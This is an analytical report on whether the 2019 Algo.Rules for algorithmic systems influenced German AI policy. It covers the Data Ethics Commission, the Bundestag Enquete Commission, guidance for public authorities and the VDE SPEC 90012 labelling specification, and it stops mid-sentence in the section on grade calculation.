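# The Algo.Rules in German and EU AI Governance: Documented Influence and Parallel Development

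## What the Algo.Rules are and how their influence can be tested

The Algo.Rules are nine rules for people who design, commission or run algorithmic systems. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in Gütersloh, and iRights.Lab, a think tank in Berlin, published them on 7 March 2019. In the rules, an algorithmic system is software that applies one or more algorithms to data and draws conclusions to solve a set problem. Examples are a program that filters job applications and one that recommends patrol routes to the police.

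The Algo.Rules have no legal force. A month after they appeared, the European Commission's independent AI advisers, the High-Level Expert Group, published ethics guidelines, and the German government's Data Ethics Commission reported that October. Parts of both documents overlap with the Algo.Rules. It is harder than it looks to establish whether any of this material came from the rules, and the answer depends on how, when and from what sources the rules were made.

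### Drafting and publication

The idea for the Algo.Rules came from "Ethics of Algorithms", a project at the Bertelsmann Stiftung. According to the Algo.Rules website, *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, the foundation started the process and commissioned iRights.Lab to manage it. Work began with an expert workshop in May 2018. Over the summer the team asked 40 experts from politics, business, civil society and academia for intensive feedback. A second workshop that autumn dealt with implementation, and at the end of the year anyone could contribute through an online consultation. The two organisations presented the finished rules at a press conference in March 2019.

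The website gives total participation as almost 500 people, while the foundation's launch post, now on the site of its project reframe[Tech], gives 400. The website text dates from 2020, after further workshops with developers and executives, so the higher figure probably includes people who joined after the rules were published. The expert round included only 40 people, so most of the rest presumably answered the online survey or came to an event.

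The draft drew on two preparatory studies. *Developing a Professional Ethics for Algorithmists* (Filipović, Koska and Paganini 2018) examined professional ethics in six occupations, including medicine and journalism, to find out what makes people follow an ethical code. The project concluded that codes work better when many people help write them, so it consulted widely. *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (Rohde 2018) analysed three existing codes for algorithms and AI.

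The Algo.Rules date from March 2019. The German text, Algo.Rules' *Regeln für die Gestaltung algorithmischer Systeme*, closes with "Stand: 7. März 2019" (as of 7 March 2019), and the catalogue entry for the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Algo.Rules* (2019) gives the same day. The launch post by reframe[Tech] (2019) followed on 14 March. Two other Bertelsmann Stiftung publications give the wrong date: the page *From principles to practice* has April 2019, and a handbook for public authorities, *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung* (2020), has 2018. The 2018 date may come from the original schedule, since the preface to Rohde's study announced the rules for the fall of that year.

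The High-Level Expert Group's guidelines came out on 8 April 2019, so dating the Algo.Rules only to "April" would leave open which text came first.

### The nine rules and their ancestors

Rohde's three codes were also available to anyone in Berlin or Brussels. The first is a statement of seven principles that the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, issued in January 2017. The second is the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to human survival. The list includes only principles that at least 90 percent of the participants supported. The third is the code of the FAT/ML community (fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning), which came out of a 2016 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. It has five principles and a "Social Impact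 Statement", a set of questions that developers answer at the design stage, before launch and after launch.

The table gives each Algo.Rule in a line, with its nearest counterpart in the three codes as Rohde summarised them.

| Rule | What it demands | Nearest earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strengthen competency | Those who build, run or decide on a system must understand how it works and what it may do | ACM (awareness), in part |
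| 2. Define responsibilities | A natural or legal person must always answer for the system's effects | All three codes |
| 3. Document goals and anticipated impact | Those responsible must record and weigh aims and expected effects before use | FAT/ML (Social Impact Statement) |
| 4. Guarantee security | Those responsible must test security before use and maintain it afterwards | Asilomar (safety), in part |
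| 5. Provide labelling | People must be able to see that an algorithm lies behind a decision or prediction | None |
| 6. Ensure intelligibility | People must be able to follow how the system reaches its decisions | All three codes |
| 7. Safeguard manageability | Humans must be able to control and change the system throughout its use | Asilomar (human control), in part |
| 8. Monitor impact | Those responsible must review the system's effects regularly | ACM and FAT/ML (auditability) |
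| 9. Establish complaint mechanisms | People must be able to get an explanation and lodge a complaint | ACM (access and redress), FAT/ML (responsibility) |

Eight of the nine rules have at least a partial precedent in one or more of three earlier documents, and the drafters also consulted others. A German commission that later asked for audits and a right of complaint could therefore have taken both from the ACM statement rather than from the Algo.Rules.

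Some of the drafters' additions directly address Rohde's criticisms. Rohde complained that none of the three codes considered banning a system that fails the test. Rule 7 ends with such a ban, stating that people should not use a system they cannot keep under control. Rohde also objected that the ACM principles are not in chronological order, since complaints come before testing. The Algo.Rules start with competence and planning and end with complaints. They clearly draw on Rohde's work here, because in a summary of the study, *Quality Criteria for Algorithms*, the Bertelsmann Stiftung named its own "#algorules" as a project that should build on these lessons.

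The drafters did not follow Rohde in every respect. Rohde wanted a catalogue that covered an algorithm's moral quality, including fairness and human rights. The drafters instead produced a list of what the website calls formal rules, without moral norms.

### Scope, addressees and legal force

The Algo.Rules call on people to document, test, label and review, but do not define which outcomes are just. The preamble invokes human rights, and rule 3 asks for attention to the risk of discrimination, but no rule is devoted to fairness or privacy. The drafters chose formal rules because, they reasoned, such rules can work in different cultures and support both ethical debate and the enforcement of existing law. That choice affects any search for the rules' influence, because a policy text built around a list of values will be structured differently even where it agrees with the Algo.Rules on particulars.

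The rules also extend beyond AI, covering both systems that learn from data and systems that follow decision rules programmed in advance. The assessment covers the setting as well as the code, including who reads the output, how they interpret it, and what they then decide. An official text that regulates "algorithmic systems" in this broad sense is closer to the Algo.Rules than one that regulates AI alone. This similarity is weak evidence of influence at best, since the ACM and FAT/ML codes were also about algorithms.

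The Algo.Rules are meant for executives, clients, data collectors, designers and operators as well as programmers, because a client or manager often sets a system's goals. This broad audience is less distinctive than the project's website suggests in listing it as one of two features that set the Algo.Rules apart from other codes. Rohde had praised the ACM principles for the same thing, noting that they assign responsibility to policymakers, clients, institutions and users.

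The rules are voluntary. They repeatedly use the word "must", but nobody can enforce them, and the drafters invited anyone to adopt, adapt and extend them. The two organisations followed up with practical guides and helped to develop an AI ethics label. The invitation to adapt the rules makes their influence hard to trace, because a ministry could rework a rule for its own purposes and leave little that anyone would recognise.

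The Algo.Rules do not claim to govern every algorithm. They are meant for systems with a significant effect on people's lives or on society, and the launch post expressly leaves car navigation and spell-checkers to a lower level of control. To show how one might draw the line, the drafters pointed to a test that Vieth and Wagner (2017), in *Calculating participation*, had worked out for the same foundation. It scores a system's potential impact on participation, meaning people's chances to take part in society (the German abbreviation is TWP):

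TWP = VA1 × VA2 × (A1 + A2 + SE1 + SE2 + K1 + K2 + K3)

The first two terms are each scored 0 or 1, and a zero in either makes the total score zero. VA1 covers whether a digital system is making decisions, and VA2 whether it evaluates people. Each of the other seven terms is scored from 0 to 2, in half points if needed, so the maximum is 14. Two concern the actors: how much power the operator has (A1) and how dependent others are on the system (A2). Two concern social embedding: how much freedom users keep to depart from the output (SE1) and how far people adapt their behaviour to it (SE2). The last three concern consequences: the number of people affected (K1), damage to arrangements based on solidarity such as public health insurance (K2), and discrimination (K3). Vieth and Wagner suggest that one might treat the impact as limited if the total is below about 3, though they leave the threshold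 open to adjustment.

A navigation system evaluates roads, not people, so VA2 is 0 and the score is 0. A program that filters job applicants meets both preconditions. Suppose it gets one point for discrimination, one for self-determination and half a point for reach, because only one company uses it. The total is 2.5, just under the threshold. If the same program spreads through a whole industry, its reach score can rise to 2 and its total to 4, even with the code unchanged.

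The arithmetic is crude because all seven criteria weigh the same, so a system with the worst possible mark for discrimination and zeros elsewhere scores 2 and falls below the threshold. Vieth and Wagner offer it as a quick check, not a substitute for a full evaluation. The Algo.Rules contain no formula, but they keep the underlying idea that the stronger a system's possible effect, the more strictly people should apply the rules. That idea was in print by June 2017, so any later official scheme of graded duties has at least one possible source older than the Algo.Rules.

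### Telling influence from resemblance

Evidence that the Algo.Rules shaped a policy comes in four grades, listed here from strongest to weakest. *Documented influence* means that an official text names the rules and bases a statement or recommendation on them. A *mention* means that the text names the rules, perhaps in a footnote or a list of initiatives, but bases nothing on them. *Contact* means that the people who wrote the rules advised a policy body, made a submission to it or sat on it, whether or not its text changed. *Similarity only* means that two texts say similar things but no record connects them. The sensible default in that case is to assume parallel development, in which both texts respond to the same problem or draw on the same earlier sources.

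The invitation to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Algo.Rules* (2019) breakfast briefing in Brussels illustrates the limits of the lower grades of evidence. On 20 March 2019, thirteen days after publication, the project's head, Carla Hustedt, was due to present the rules and discuss how European stakeholders could make ethical guidelines more binding. The foundation clearly wanted a policy audience, but the invitation is not evidence of what anyone in that audience later wrote.

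If someone reads an official text in full, including the footnotes, and finds no mention of the Algo.Rules, the text contains no documented influence, though its drafters may still have borrowed from them without credit. A text that nobody has been able to open supports no conclusion either way.

Three checks help with the cases in between, and the first is timing. A text finished before 7 March 2019 cannot be based on the published rules, and a long report that appeared a few weeks later was probably mostly written by then. But the drafters consulted widely during 2018, so a participant could have shared ideas from the process before publication. Participants from politics and public administration could also have contributed ideas of their own, so where an official text and the Algo.Rules agree, the influence may have run from policymakers to the rules.

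The next step is to look for rival sources, and there were many. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 major guidelines, which did not include the Algo.Rules. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of them, transparency in 15 and human oversight in 12.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how much a match with the Algo.Rules raises the probability of influence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an official text drew on the rules, then finds that it requires clear accountability. If drafters who used the rules would always include this requirement, and 17 in 21 of those who did not would include it too, the odds of influence rise by a factor of 21/17, or about 1.24, and the probability rises from 10 to 12 percent. For human oversight, the factor is 21/12 and the probability rises to 16 percent. For a requirement found in only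 one of 21 codes, the factor would be 21 and the probability would rise to 70 percent. These figures are upper limits, based on a small sample that excluded purely national documents. Multiplying the factors together would be a mistake, because codes that require accountability tend to require transparency as well.

The check on wording therefore looks for rare clauses. The Algo.Rules have a few candidates. Under rule 6, developers should consider whether a simpler system would do the job without a significant loss of quality. Rule 9 lets organisations demand information on behalf of an affected person. Comparisons with German policy texts have to use the German version of the rules, because the English translation differs from it in places. In rule 7, for example, the English requires a system to be "manageable", while the German word is *gestaltbar*, meaning open to being shaped.

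Rule 5, on labelling, is a good test case because it is the only rule without a precedent in Rohde's three codes. Suppose a ministry paper from late 2019 required chatbots to identify themselves as machines. That would not be enough to show the influence of the Algo.Rules, even though the dates fit and rule 5 calls for the same thing, above all where a system imitates a human in language or appearance. The High-Level Expert Group had also called for it by then, as had the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, in its 2019 AI principles. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls for making people aware of their interactions with AI systems, and the accompanying rationale names chatbots. That rationale also covers algorithmic decisions and predictions, as rule 5 does, so the same breadth in a ministry paper would not point to the Algo.Rules either.

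The imaginary paper therefore shows only similarity. A footnote naming the Algo.Rules would count as a mention, and a sentence explicitly adopting the labelling duty from rule 5 would count as documented influence. Proof that iRights.Lab had advised the ministry would establish contact, but not where the chatbot clause came from.

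## German federal policy: the Data Ethics Commission and the Bundestag

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, established its Enquete Commission on AI on 26 June 2018, and the federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission on 18 July. Both commissions took up much the same subject as the Algo.Rules, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung and iRights.Lab were collecting comments on their draft of the rules that summer. Both commissions were still working when the Algo.Rules came out in March 2019, so the timing would have allowed either to use them.

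### The Data Ethics Commission

The government gave the Data Ethics Commission one year to develop ethical benchmarks and recommendations, and sent it questions on algorithm-based decision-making, AI and data. The 16 members included lawyers, ethicists, computer scientists and data protection officials, as well as the president of the Federation of German Industries and the head of vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. The English executive summary of the commission's opinion (October 2019) lists the members' posts, none of which is at the Bertelsmann Stiftung or iRights.Lab.

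The commission's one-year schedule was tight for people from such different disciplines. It met for at least two days every month, as its member Marit Hansen recalled in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), the journal of a German association of computer professionals. Its final report, which the justice ministry presented on 23 October 2019, had 240 pages and 75 recommendations, according to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019).

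Forty of those recommendations concern algorithmic systems. The executive summary's chapter on these systems does not mention the Algo.Rules, iRights.Lab or the Bertelsmann Stiftung. But it mentions hardly any outside initiatives and has no footnotes, so it would probably have left out a citation even if the full opinion had one. Whether the 240-page opinion cites the Algo.Rules remains an open question, and the comparison below can show only that the contents are similar.

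The commission's position closely matches the Algo.Rules on two points. It treated AI as just one variant of an algorithmic system, and it wanted any assessment to cover the people who build and use a system as well as the software. However, the broad scope has an obvious origin in the commission's own brief, in which the government had included algorithm-based decision-making in July 2018, more than seven months before the rules appeared.

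The commission's proposal on labelling also nearly matches the Algo.Rules. It wanted the law to require operators to disclose when and to what extent they use an algorithmic system, if the system could do at least some harm. The requirement would apply even to harmless systems if people might mistake them for humans in an ethically problematic way. Rule 5 has the same two parts, but so do the OECD's principles, which had already been published.

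The rarer clauses of the Algo.Rules are a better test of influence. Rule 6 calls for considering a simpler system. The commission came close to this when it wrote that the duty to justify official decisions individually may limit the state's use of "overly complex algorithmic systems", but it based this on a principle of German administrative law and applied it only to public authorities. Rule 9 lets organisations demand information on behalf of an affected person. The commission made two related proposals, which were to give journalists and researchers access to certain information even when the system does not affect them, and to let consumer associations sue without authorisation from individuals. It described lawsuits by associations as a long-standing feature of German law, which is a more likely origin for the second proposal than a voluntary code seven months old.

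The Algo.Rules are voluntary, whereas the commission held that regulation is necessary and that ethical principles cannot replace it.

### Five levels of criticality

The opinion is best known for sorting algorithmic systems by their "criticality", meaning their potential for harm, and assigning heavier duties to systems at higher levels.

| Level | Potential for harm | What the commission proposed |
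|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Nothing beyond the quality requirements that apply to any product |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, closer oversight, possibly through a live interface for the supervisor, and publication of the factors in the calculation and their weights |
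| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

An assessor assigns a system to a level based on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the damage to each person, the number of people affected and the harm to society as a whole, which can exceed the sum of individual harms. Likelihood depends partly on the algorithm's role in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects. The assessor may also consider whether the operator is the state or a company, and how much market power a company has. The commission treated public authorities as especially sensitive users and wanted at least a comprehensive risk assessment from them. Because that duty otherwise starts at level 2, few state systems would count as level 1.

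The Algo.Rules also vary in strictness, but by a looser test than the commission's. The greater a system's possible effect on people's lives or on society, the more strictly people should apply the rules. The commission called for more stringent requirements as the potential for harm increases. The two sentences are structured alike, and a reader could easily take one for a paraphrase of the other.

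The German terms differ, however. The commission wrote of *Schädigungspotenzial*, the potential to do damage. The preamble to the Algo.Rules refers to decisions with *erhebliche Auswirkungen*, considerable effects, which can be good. A program that matches school-leavers to university places changes many lives even if it works perfectly. That is enough to justify strict treatment under the Algo.Rules, whereas the commission would first have asked what could go wrong and how badly.

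The commission's approach differs more from Vieth and Wagner's scoring formula. Both consider the operator's power, the number of people affected and discrimination, among other factors, but the formula gives zero to any system that does not evaluate people. The control software of a driverless train evaluates track and signals, so it scores zero even if a fault could kill hundreds of passengers. The commission counted life and physical integrity among the rights at stake, and such software could rank near the top of its scale. The commission also considered probability and reversibility, for which the formula has no separate terms.

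Vieth and Wagner were more exact than the commission about how to classify a system. They gave scores and a provisional threshold, so two people can at least compare their calculations. The commission left the legislature to develop the criteria for assigning a system to a level, and its summary gives no worked example, so a company reading the summary in 2019 could not have calculated its own level.

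The idea of graded duties had other sources. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, duties already depend on the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights. The commission discussed the GDPR at length, and its two-part test is almost the same. The evidence so far shows only a similarity between the commission's scheme and the Algo.Rules.

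### The accountability code and Mario Martini

In Recommendation 59, at first sight the most likely place to find the Algo.Rules, the commission considered an "Algorithmic Accountability Code" for operators. An independent body with equal representation, free of state influence, would draft the code, and civil society would have to take part. The law could then require operators to sign a declaration that they will comply. The commission took inspiration from the "comply or explain" model in corporate governance, in which a company either follows a code or gives its reasons for departing from it.

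The commission proposed that a new body write a code for algorithmic systems, although Germany already had one in the seven-month-old Algo.Rules, which civil society had helped to draft. In the summary, the commission did not propose the Algo.Rules or any other existing code as a starting point.

The commission had a closer source among its own members. Mario Martini, a professor of public law in Speyer, sat on the commission and also wrote a study on the control of algorithms for the consumer federation vzbv (2019), which published it in July, three months before the commission's opinion. The study's chapter on self-regulation has a section called "Algorithmic Responsibility Codex". Klaus Müller, who ran the federation, was also a member of the commission.

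The resemblance extends beyond the name. Martini's table of contents places the code directly after auditing, and the commission also dealt with audit standards just before its own code. Martini discussed strict liability (liability without fault), which the commission considered in recommendation 75. He also covered legal action by competitors and by consumer associations, both of which appear in recommendation 64. This cluster of shared proposals is much harder to attribute to chance than a single shared demand for accountability.

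The evidence does not show who influenced whom. The commission had been meeting for months by July 2019, so Martini may have brought the idea to his colleagues or carried their discussions into his study. He may also have read the Algo.Rules, which were four months old by then. But recommendation 59 can be explained without the Algo.Rules, because Martini, a member of the commission, had written up a very similar proposal, under a very similar name, within the same few months.

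### The Enquete Commission and its advisers

An Enquete Commission is a parliamentary inquiry in which members of the Bundestag work with outside experts. This one had 19 of each and first met on 27 September 2018. According to the English summary of its final report (Bundestag 2020), its task was to examine the effects of AI on society, the economy and the environment and to develop recommendations for lawmakers. It divided into six project groups, on business, government, health, work and education, mobility, and the media.

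The report appeared on 28 October 2020 as Bundestag paper 19/23700, after 94 meetings of the commission and its groups. It has about 800 pages, including 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them. These figures come from Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who compiled a selection of passages for trade unionists.

Carla Hustedt, who led the development of the Algo.Rules at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, advised the Data Ethics Commission in 2019 on the transparency of algorithmic systems. The source, reframe[Tech]'s *Carla Hustedt*, is a profile on the site of the foundation's own project. It gives neither the session nor the month, so her advice may have come before or after the rules were published. Readers can check her involvement against the commission's final report, which lists the guests of the full commission in annex 2.4.11 and those of the project groups in annex 2.4.12. The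 commission also published the presentations from its full meetings.

A second link has less to do with Hustedt and may matter more. Alexander Filipović, one of the commission's 19 experts, was the lead author of *Developing a Professional Ethics for Algorithmists*, one of the two preparatory studies for the Algo.Rules. As a member, he could do more than an invited adviser, who only gets a hearing. He could take part in the drafting and dissent from the result, and he did join the Christian Democrats' objections to the recommendations on data. His part in the study does not mean that he argued for the rules, or that the other 37 members would have listened.

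The case of Katharina Zweig, another of the experts and a computer scientist who runs the Algorithm Accountability Lab in Kaiserslautern, is less clear. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, the list of project group members, names her as a deputy member for the left-wing party Die Linke, apparently in the group on AI and government. That group covered public administration, where the transparency of algorithms matters a great deal. Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018), which announced her appointment, mentions a joint study of Google search results with the campaign group AlgorithmWatch but does not mention the Bertelsmann Stiftung. The omission is weak evidence that she had no ties to the foundation, since such notices rarely list all of a researcher's partners,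 and even a joint publication with it would count only as contact.

### Traces in the Enquete report

If Hustedt's advice influenced the Enquete Commission, the effect should appear in what the commission wrote about transparency. On page 64 of its report, the commission recommended limiting special requirements to high-risk applications and justifying any demand for transparency by the system's criticality (*Kritikalität*) in the specific case. *Kritikalität* was the Data Ethics Commission's term, and the Enquete Commission listed that body's work among the policy initiatives surrounding its own. The term therefore traces back to the Data Ethics Commission. On the same page, the Enquete Commission recommended voluntary commitments for AI systems as one tool among several. It gave no examples, although the Algo.Rules would have been a natural one.

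The commission based its argument for transparency in public administration on Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, under which people must be able to challenge any state measure in court. Where an official has discretion, a court can review the decision only if it knows the main considerations behind it. The commission reasoned that authorities could not use neural networks for such decisions as long as the networks remained black boxes, because a court could not see those considerations. This requirement is stricter than rule 6 of the Algo.Rules, on intelligibility, and the constitutional argument for it does not depend on the Algo.Rules.

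The Enquete Commission also considered software that only advises a clerk. It held that whether using such software requires a statutory basis depends on how often clerks simply follow the recommendation, because a recommendation that nobody overrules is in practice a decision. The Algo.Rules and the Data Ethics Commission both address how people interpret and use a system's output. The Data Ethics Commission had a separate category for human decisions that an algorithm shapes so strongly that little real choice remains, so the Enquete Commission again had an official source available on this point.

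Trade unions were another source. Lothar Schröder, who compiled the selection of passages with the Social Democrat René Röspel, had sat on the board of the services union ver.di until September 2019 and was one of the commission's experts. At the front of the selection he set out 21 of the union's demands on AI and marked how far, in his view, the commission had adopted each. He counted 15 as fully adopted, four as partly adopted and two as not adopted at all. The 15 include four that correspond closely to Algo.Rules:

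- Anyone who uses a chatbot must always make that clear (rule 5).
- AI must be transparent and demonstrably controllable at all times (rules 6 and 7).
- Before anyone uses an AI system, there must be a binding check for dangers (rule 3).
- Nobody may use AI to obscure human responsibility (rule 2).

Schröder was assessing his own side's success, so his assessment is probably generous. His list is still useful because it shows a second route for these ideas within the commission. Ver.di had a full member who pressed its demands for two years, while the Algo.Rules were connected to the commission through, at a minimum, one adviser and a member who had worked on a preparatory study.

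The report's scope also suggests that the commission did not work from the Algo.Rules. The commission concentrated on learning systems and used "AI system" to mean only those. The Algo.Rules also cover software that follows fixed, pre-programmed rules, which drafters working from them would have had to drop.

The full 800-page report may still cite the Algo.Rules, as may the Data Ethics Commission's opinion. Schröder and Röspel chose passages relevant to work and unions, and their footnotes give page references to the report, apparently in place of its own notes. The evidence supports a grade of contact but does not demonstrate an effect on the recommendations.

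### The AI strategy and the law implementing the AI Act

The federal government's AI strategy dates from 2018, so it cannot draw on the finished Algo.Rules. By 1 February 2019, five weeks before the rules were published, the research ministry was already answering parliamentary questions about implementing the strategy (Bundesregierung, 2019). Its officials could at most have known the draft at that point.

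The Algo.Rules are more likely to have influenced the 2020 update of the strategy. In written questions, members of the Bundestag asked the government what it would change in light of the Data Ethics Commission's work and how it would use the Enquete Commission's findings. They thus expected the work of both commissions to inform the revised strategy. Any ideas from the Algo.Rules in the commissions' reports could have reached the update this way, quite possibly without attribution. It is not established whether the update names the rules.

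On 23 March 2026, the Bundestag's digital affairs committee held a hearing on the bill to implement the AI Act in Germany. AlgorithmWatch sent a written statement, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Sombetzki, 2026). The Bundestag's list of invited experts, *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen*, also includes a professor of AI from Deggendorf and representatives of two industry associations, Bitkom and the German AI Association.

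On 10 June, the same committee reported on a motion by Die Linke about the social risks of AI (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). The party argued that AI is no cure-all and that the federal administration has a particular duty to examine AI's risks critically. That concern is close to the Algo.Rules, but it is also close to nearly everything either commission wrote about the state. A footnote in these papers may still name the rules, but there is no special reason to expect one, because a committee working on the implementing bill can take its list of duties from the AI Act.

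## Guidance for public authorities and the route into technical standards

In 2020 the Bertelsmann Stiftung and iRights.Lab also tried to bring the Algo.Rules into practice beyond commissions and lawmakers, through guides for people who build and buy software and a rating method meant for technical standards. A guide works only if somebody chooses to follow it, but a standard can reach further because a customer can write it into a contract with a supplier who has never heard of the rules behind it.

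### The developer guide

The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules* came out in June 2020. Michael Puntschuh of iRights.Lab and Lajla Fetic of the foundation wrote it for developers and their managers. They cited a survey by the think tank Doteveryone in which about 60 percent of people developing AI suspected their products might have bad effects on individuals or society, and 78 percent wanted practical help thinking about such effects.

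For each rule, the guide gives an explanation, some conditions for success and a list of questions. Under the complaints rule, for example, a team asks who will handle complaints, how it will decide which ones to pursue, and whether a human will look at the case again. Puntschuh and Fetic deliberately gave no detailed procedure. They encouraged teams to begin wherever they could get quick results, while keeping all nine rules in view. This makes it easy to start, but a company could stop after one workshop and still say it uses the Algo.Rules.

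A team first estimates how much its system matters. Software that runs a cooling unit needs less scrutiny than software that diagnoses hospital patients. The guide takes its test from Krafft and Zweig (2019), who looked at how severe the potential harm is and how much people depend on the system. The test also covers how likely the harm is and whether anyone can reverse the decision. On these points the foundation's material moved away from Vieth and Wagner's formula and closer to the Data Ethics Commission's scheme, though the foundation named Krafft and Zweig as its source.

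### One rule in the handbook for public administration

The handbook for public authorities followed in December 2020. It divides a project into 22 steps across three phases (planning, development and operation) and assigns the work to eleven roles, from the head of an authority to outside evaluators. The complaints rule appears in all three phases.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung asks officials to consider, at the planning stage, how many people the software will affect, whether those people can avoid it, and whether its decisions need to be reversible. Most families cannot easily find an alternative to a municipal place, so the city should decide before it has a supplier that staff must be able to overturn a ranking.

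Procurement falls under development, where the city has to turn that decision into a requirement. The handbook offers two kinds of wording. The looser one sets the goal that users and affected people must have easily accessible ways to complain. The stricter one prescribes the means, requiring that they can contest a result and that a human reviews it. Setting a goal leaves the supplier free to find a good solution, while prescribing the means is easier to enforce but may exclude a better idea. The city can put either wording into the tender, the criteria for scoring bids or the contract.

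Once the program is running, the city names an office to deal with complaints, sets out a procedure and accepts anonymous reports. Humans review the problematic cases. The city also has to search the complaints for patterns, repair any damage and set money aside for corrections. If single parents complain unusually often, it should correct individual places and also look for a fault in the ranking. In especially critical cases it should consider switching the program off.

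The Algo.Rules extend the right to demand information to organisations, including those acting in their own legitimate interest. The developer guide keeps this rare clause and names consumer associations and anti-discrimination bodies as examples, but the handbook's sample wording for tenders mentions only users and affected people. The remaining right to contest a result and have a human review it is much the same as what Article 22 of the GDPR already grants for certain automated decisions. If a city copied the sample wording exactly, nobody could therefore tell from the tender that it had done so.

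### Have authorities adopted the rules?

It remains unclear whether any federal, state or municipal authority names the Algo.Rules in its own guidelines, tenders or laws. The handbook, published 21 months after the rules, names no authority that had adopted them, even though an example would have helped to persuade others. This is modest evidence against early uptake, but it does not cover the years since.

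The handbook does describe three real systems, and a reader could mistake them for adopters:

| System | What it does | When work began | Example of practice in the handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS, Austrian employment service | Estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorts them into three groups | 2015 | Advisers can correct wrong data, and the system recalculates the score |
| SKALA, police in North Rhine-Westphalia | Forecasts where burglaries and car thefts are likely | 2015 | Developers compared several models and chose the easiest to understand |
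| Bobbi, city of Berlin | Answers questions about public services in a chat | 2014 | Users can give each answer a thumbs up or thumbs down |

All three projects began years before March 2019, so their basic designs cannot come from the published rules. The Bertelsmann Stiftung wrote that the systems do not satisfy all its ethical demands and that it was neither promoting nor judging them. The Austrian service had halted AMAS in August 2020 after criticism. The thumb ratings on Bobbi's answers help its developers find bad ones, but they fall well short of the explanation and complaint procedure in rule 9.

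SKALA's developers chose a decision tree over a neural network so that police officers could follow the results, a choice consistent with Rule 6. The system was already running in 16 police districts in 2018, so at least one German authority had reached this idea without the finished Algo.Rules.

Work on the handbook also included consulting public employees and surveying their needs, which establishes contact. The handbook relies on government policy for authority, advising officials to quote the federal AI strategy when they have to justify ethical requirements to their superiors. In this case the Algo.Rules project cites the state, while documented influence would require the reverse.

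### The AI Ethics Impact Group and its label

The route into standards began in 2019, when the Bertelsmann Stiftung formed the AI Ethics Impact Group with VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, which also sets standards. In April 2020 the group published its working paper *From Principles to Practice*, with Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE as lead author. The other contributors included iRights.Lab and philosophers, computer scientists and technology assessors from several German universities and institutes.

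Katharina Zweig's lab in Kaiserslautern also contributed. Zweig was a member of the Enquete Commission at the time, so the work was another contact between the Algo.Rules' publisher and the commission.

The group proposed a label like the one on refrigerators, with a grade from A to G for each of several values. A buyer could then see that one product does well on privacy and another on transparency. To get from a value to a grade, the group used what it called the VCIO model, after values, criteria, indicators and observables. The complaints rule again makes a convenient example:

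1. The *value* is accountability, which is too abstract for anyone to measure.
2. A *criterion* says what fulfilling it involves, such as an organisation answering for its system after the event.
3. An *indicator* is a question that bears on the criterion, such as how easily people can reach a feedback channel.
4. An *observable* is a fact that answers the question, for instance that only users can reach it. Each observable has a grade.

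The lower levels do not follow logically from the higher ones. People who agree that accountability matters may still disagree about whether a feedback channel is a good sign of it, and the group accepted that each level needs new value judgements. The letters on the label depend partly on those judgements, although they look like measurements.

Whether a system's grade is acceptable depends on how the system is used. A factory machine, for example, may need less transparency than a medical program that uses patients' data. The group therefore added a risk matrix that classifies applications by the intensity of potential harm and by people's dependence on the decision. Its five classes range from class 0, which needs no regulation, to class 4, where nobody should use AI.

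The Algo.Rules were a documented motive for the group's work but had much less influence on its method. The Bertelsmann Stiftung presented the project as a response to the problem of getting organisations to apply its own rules. The Algo.Rules contain no grades or measurements, so the VCIO model must have another source. The matrix uses the same two factors as Krafft and Zweig. The six values on the label (transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability) came from an analysis of more than 100 guidelines, and the Algo.Rules have no separate rule for privacy, justice or the environment.

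The group's examples of transparency requirements included using the simplest and most intelligible system, with due regard for efficiency and accuracy. This is the detail most likely to have come directly from the Algo.Rules, because it is very close to the rare clause in rule 6, and iRights.Lab, which had helped to write that clause, was in the group. Given the SKALA case, however, the match should not be treated as proof.

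One member, the philosopher Andreas Kaminski of the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, had doubts about labels in general. He told the University of Stuttgart that certifying AI against ethical criteria invites people to exploit grey areas, and that it is often unclear who ultimately decides.

### VDE SPEC 90012

VDE then turned the method into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, published on 25 April 2022. Hallensleben headed the project and, according to VDE (2022), kept the energy label as the model and VCIO as the scientific basis. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) credited the VCIO model to the AI Ethics Impact Group and quoted its working paper at length. The SPEC's adoption of the method from the working paper is therefore documented influence.

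A VDE SPEC is easier to produce than a full standard because a consortium writes it and not every interested party has to take part. In this case, VDE also published no draft beforehand. Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum initiated the work. The 17 other experts in the project group included four from BASF and three from Siemens, along with Thilo Hagendorff, whose comparison of ethics guidelines had left out the Algo.Rules. Two came from iRights.Lab, including Puntschuh, co-author of both Algo.Rules guides.

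To calculate a grade under the SPEC, the assessor counts an A as 0, a B as 1 and so on up to 6 for a G. The assessor averages the indicators under each criterion, rounds to a whole number, and then does the same with the criteria under each value. An A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, a B.

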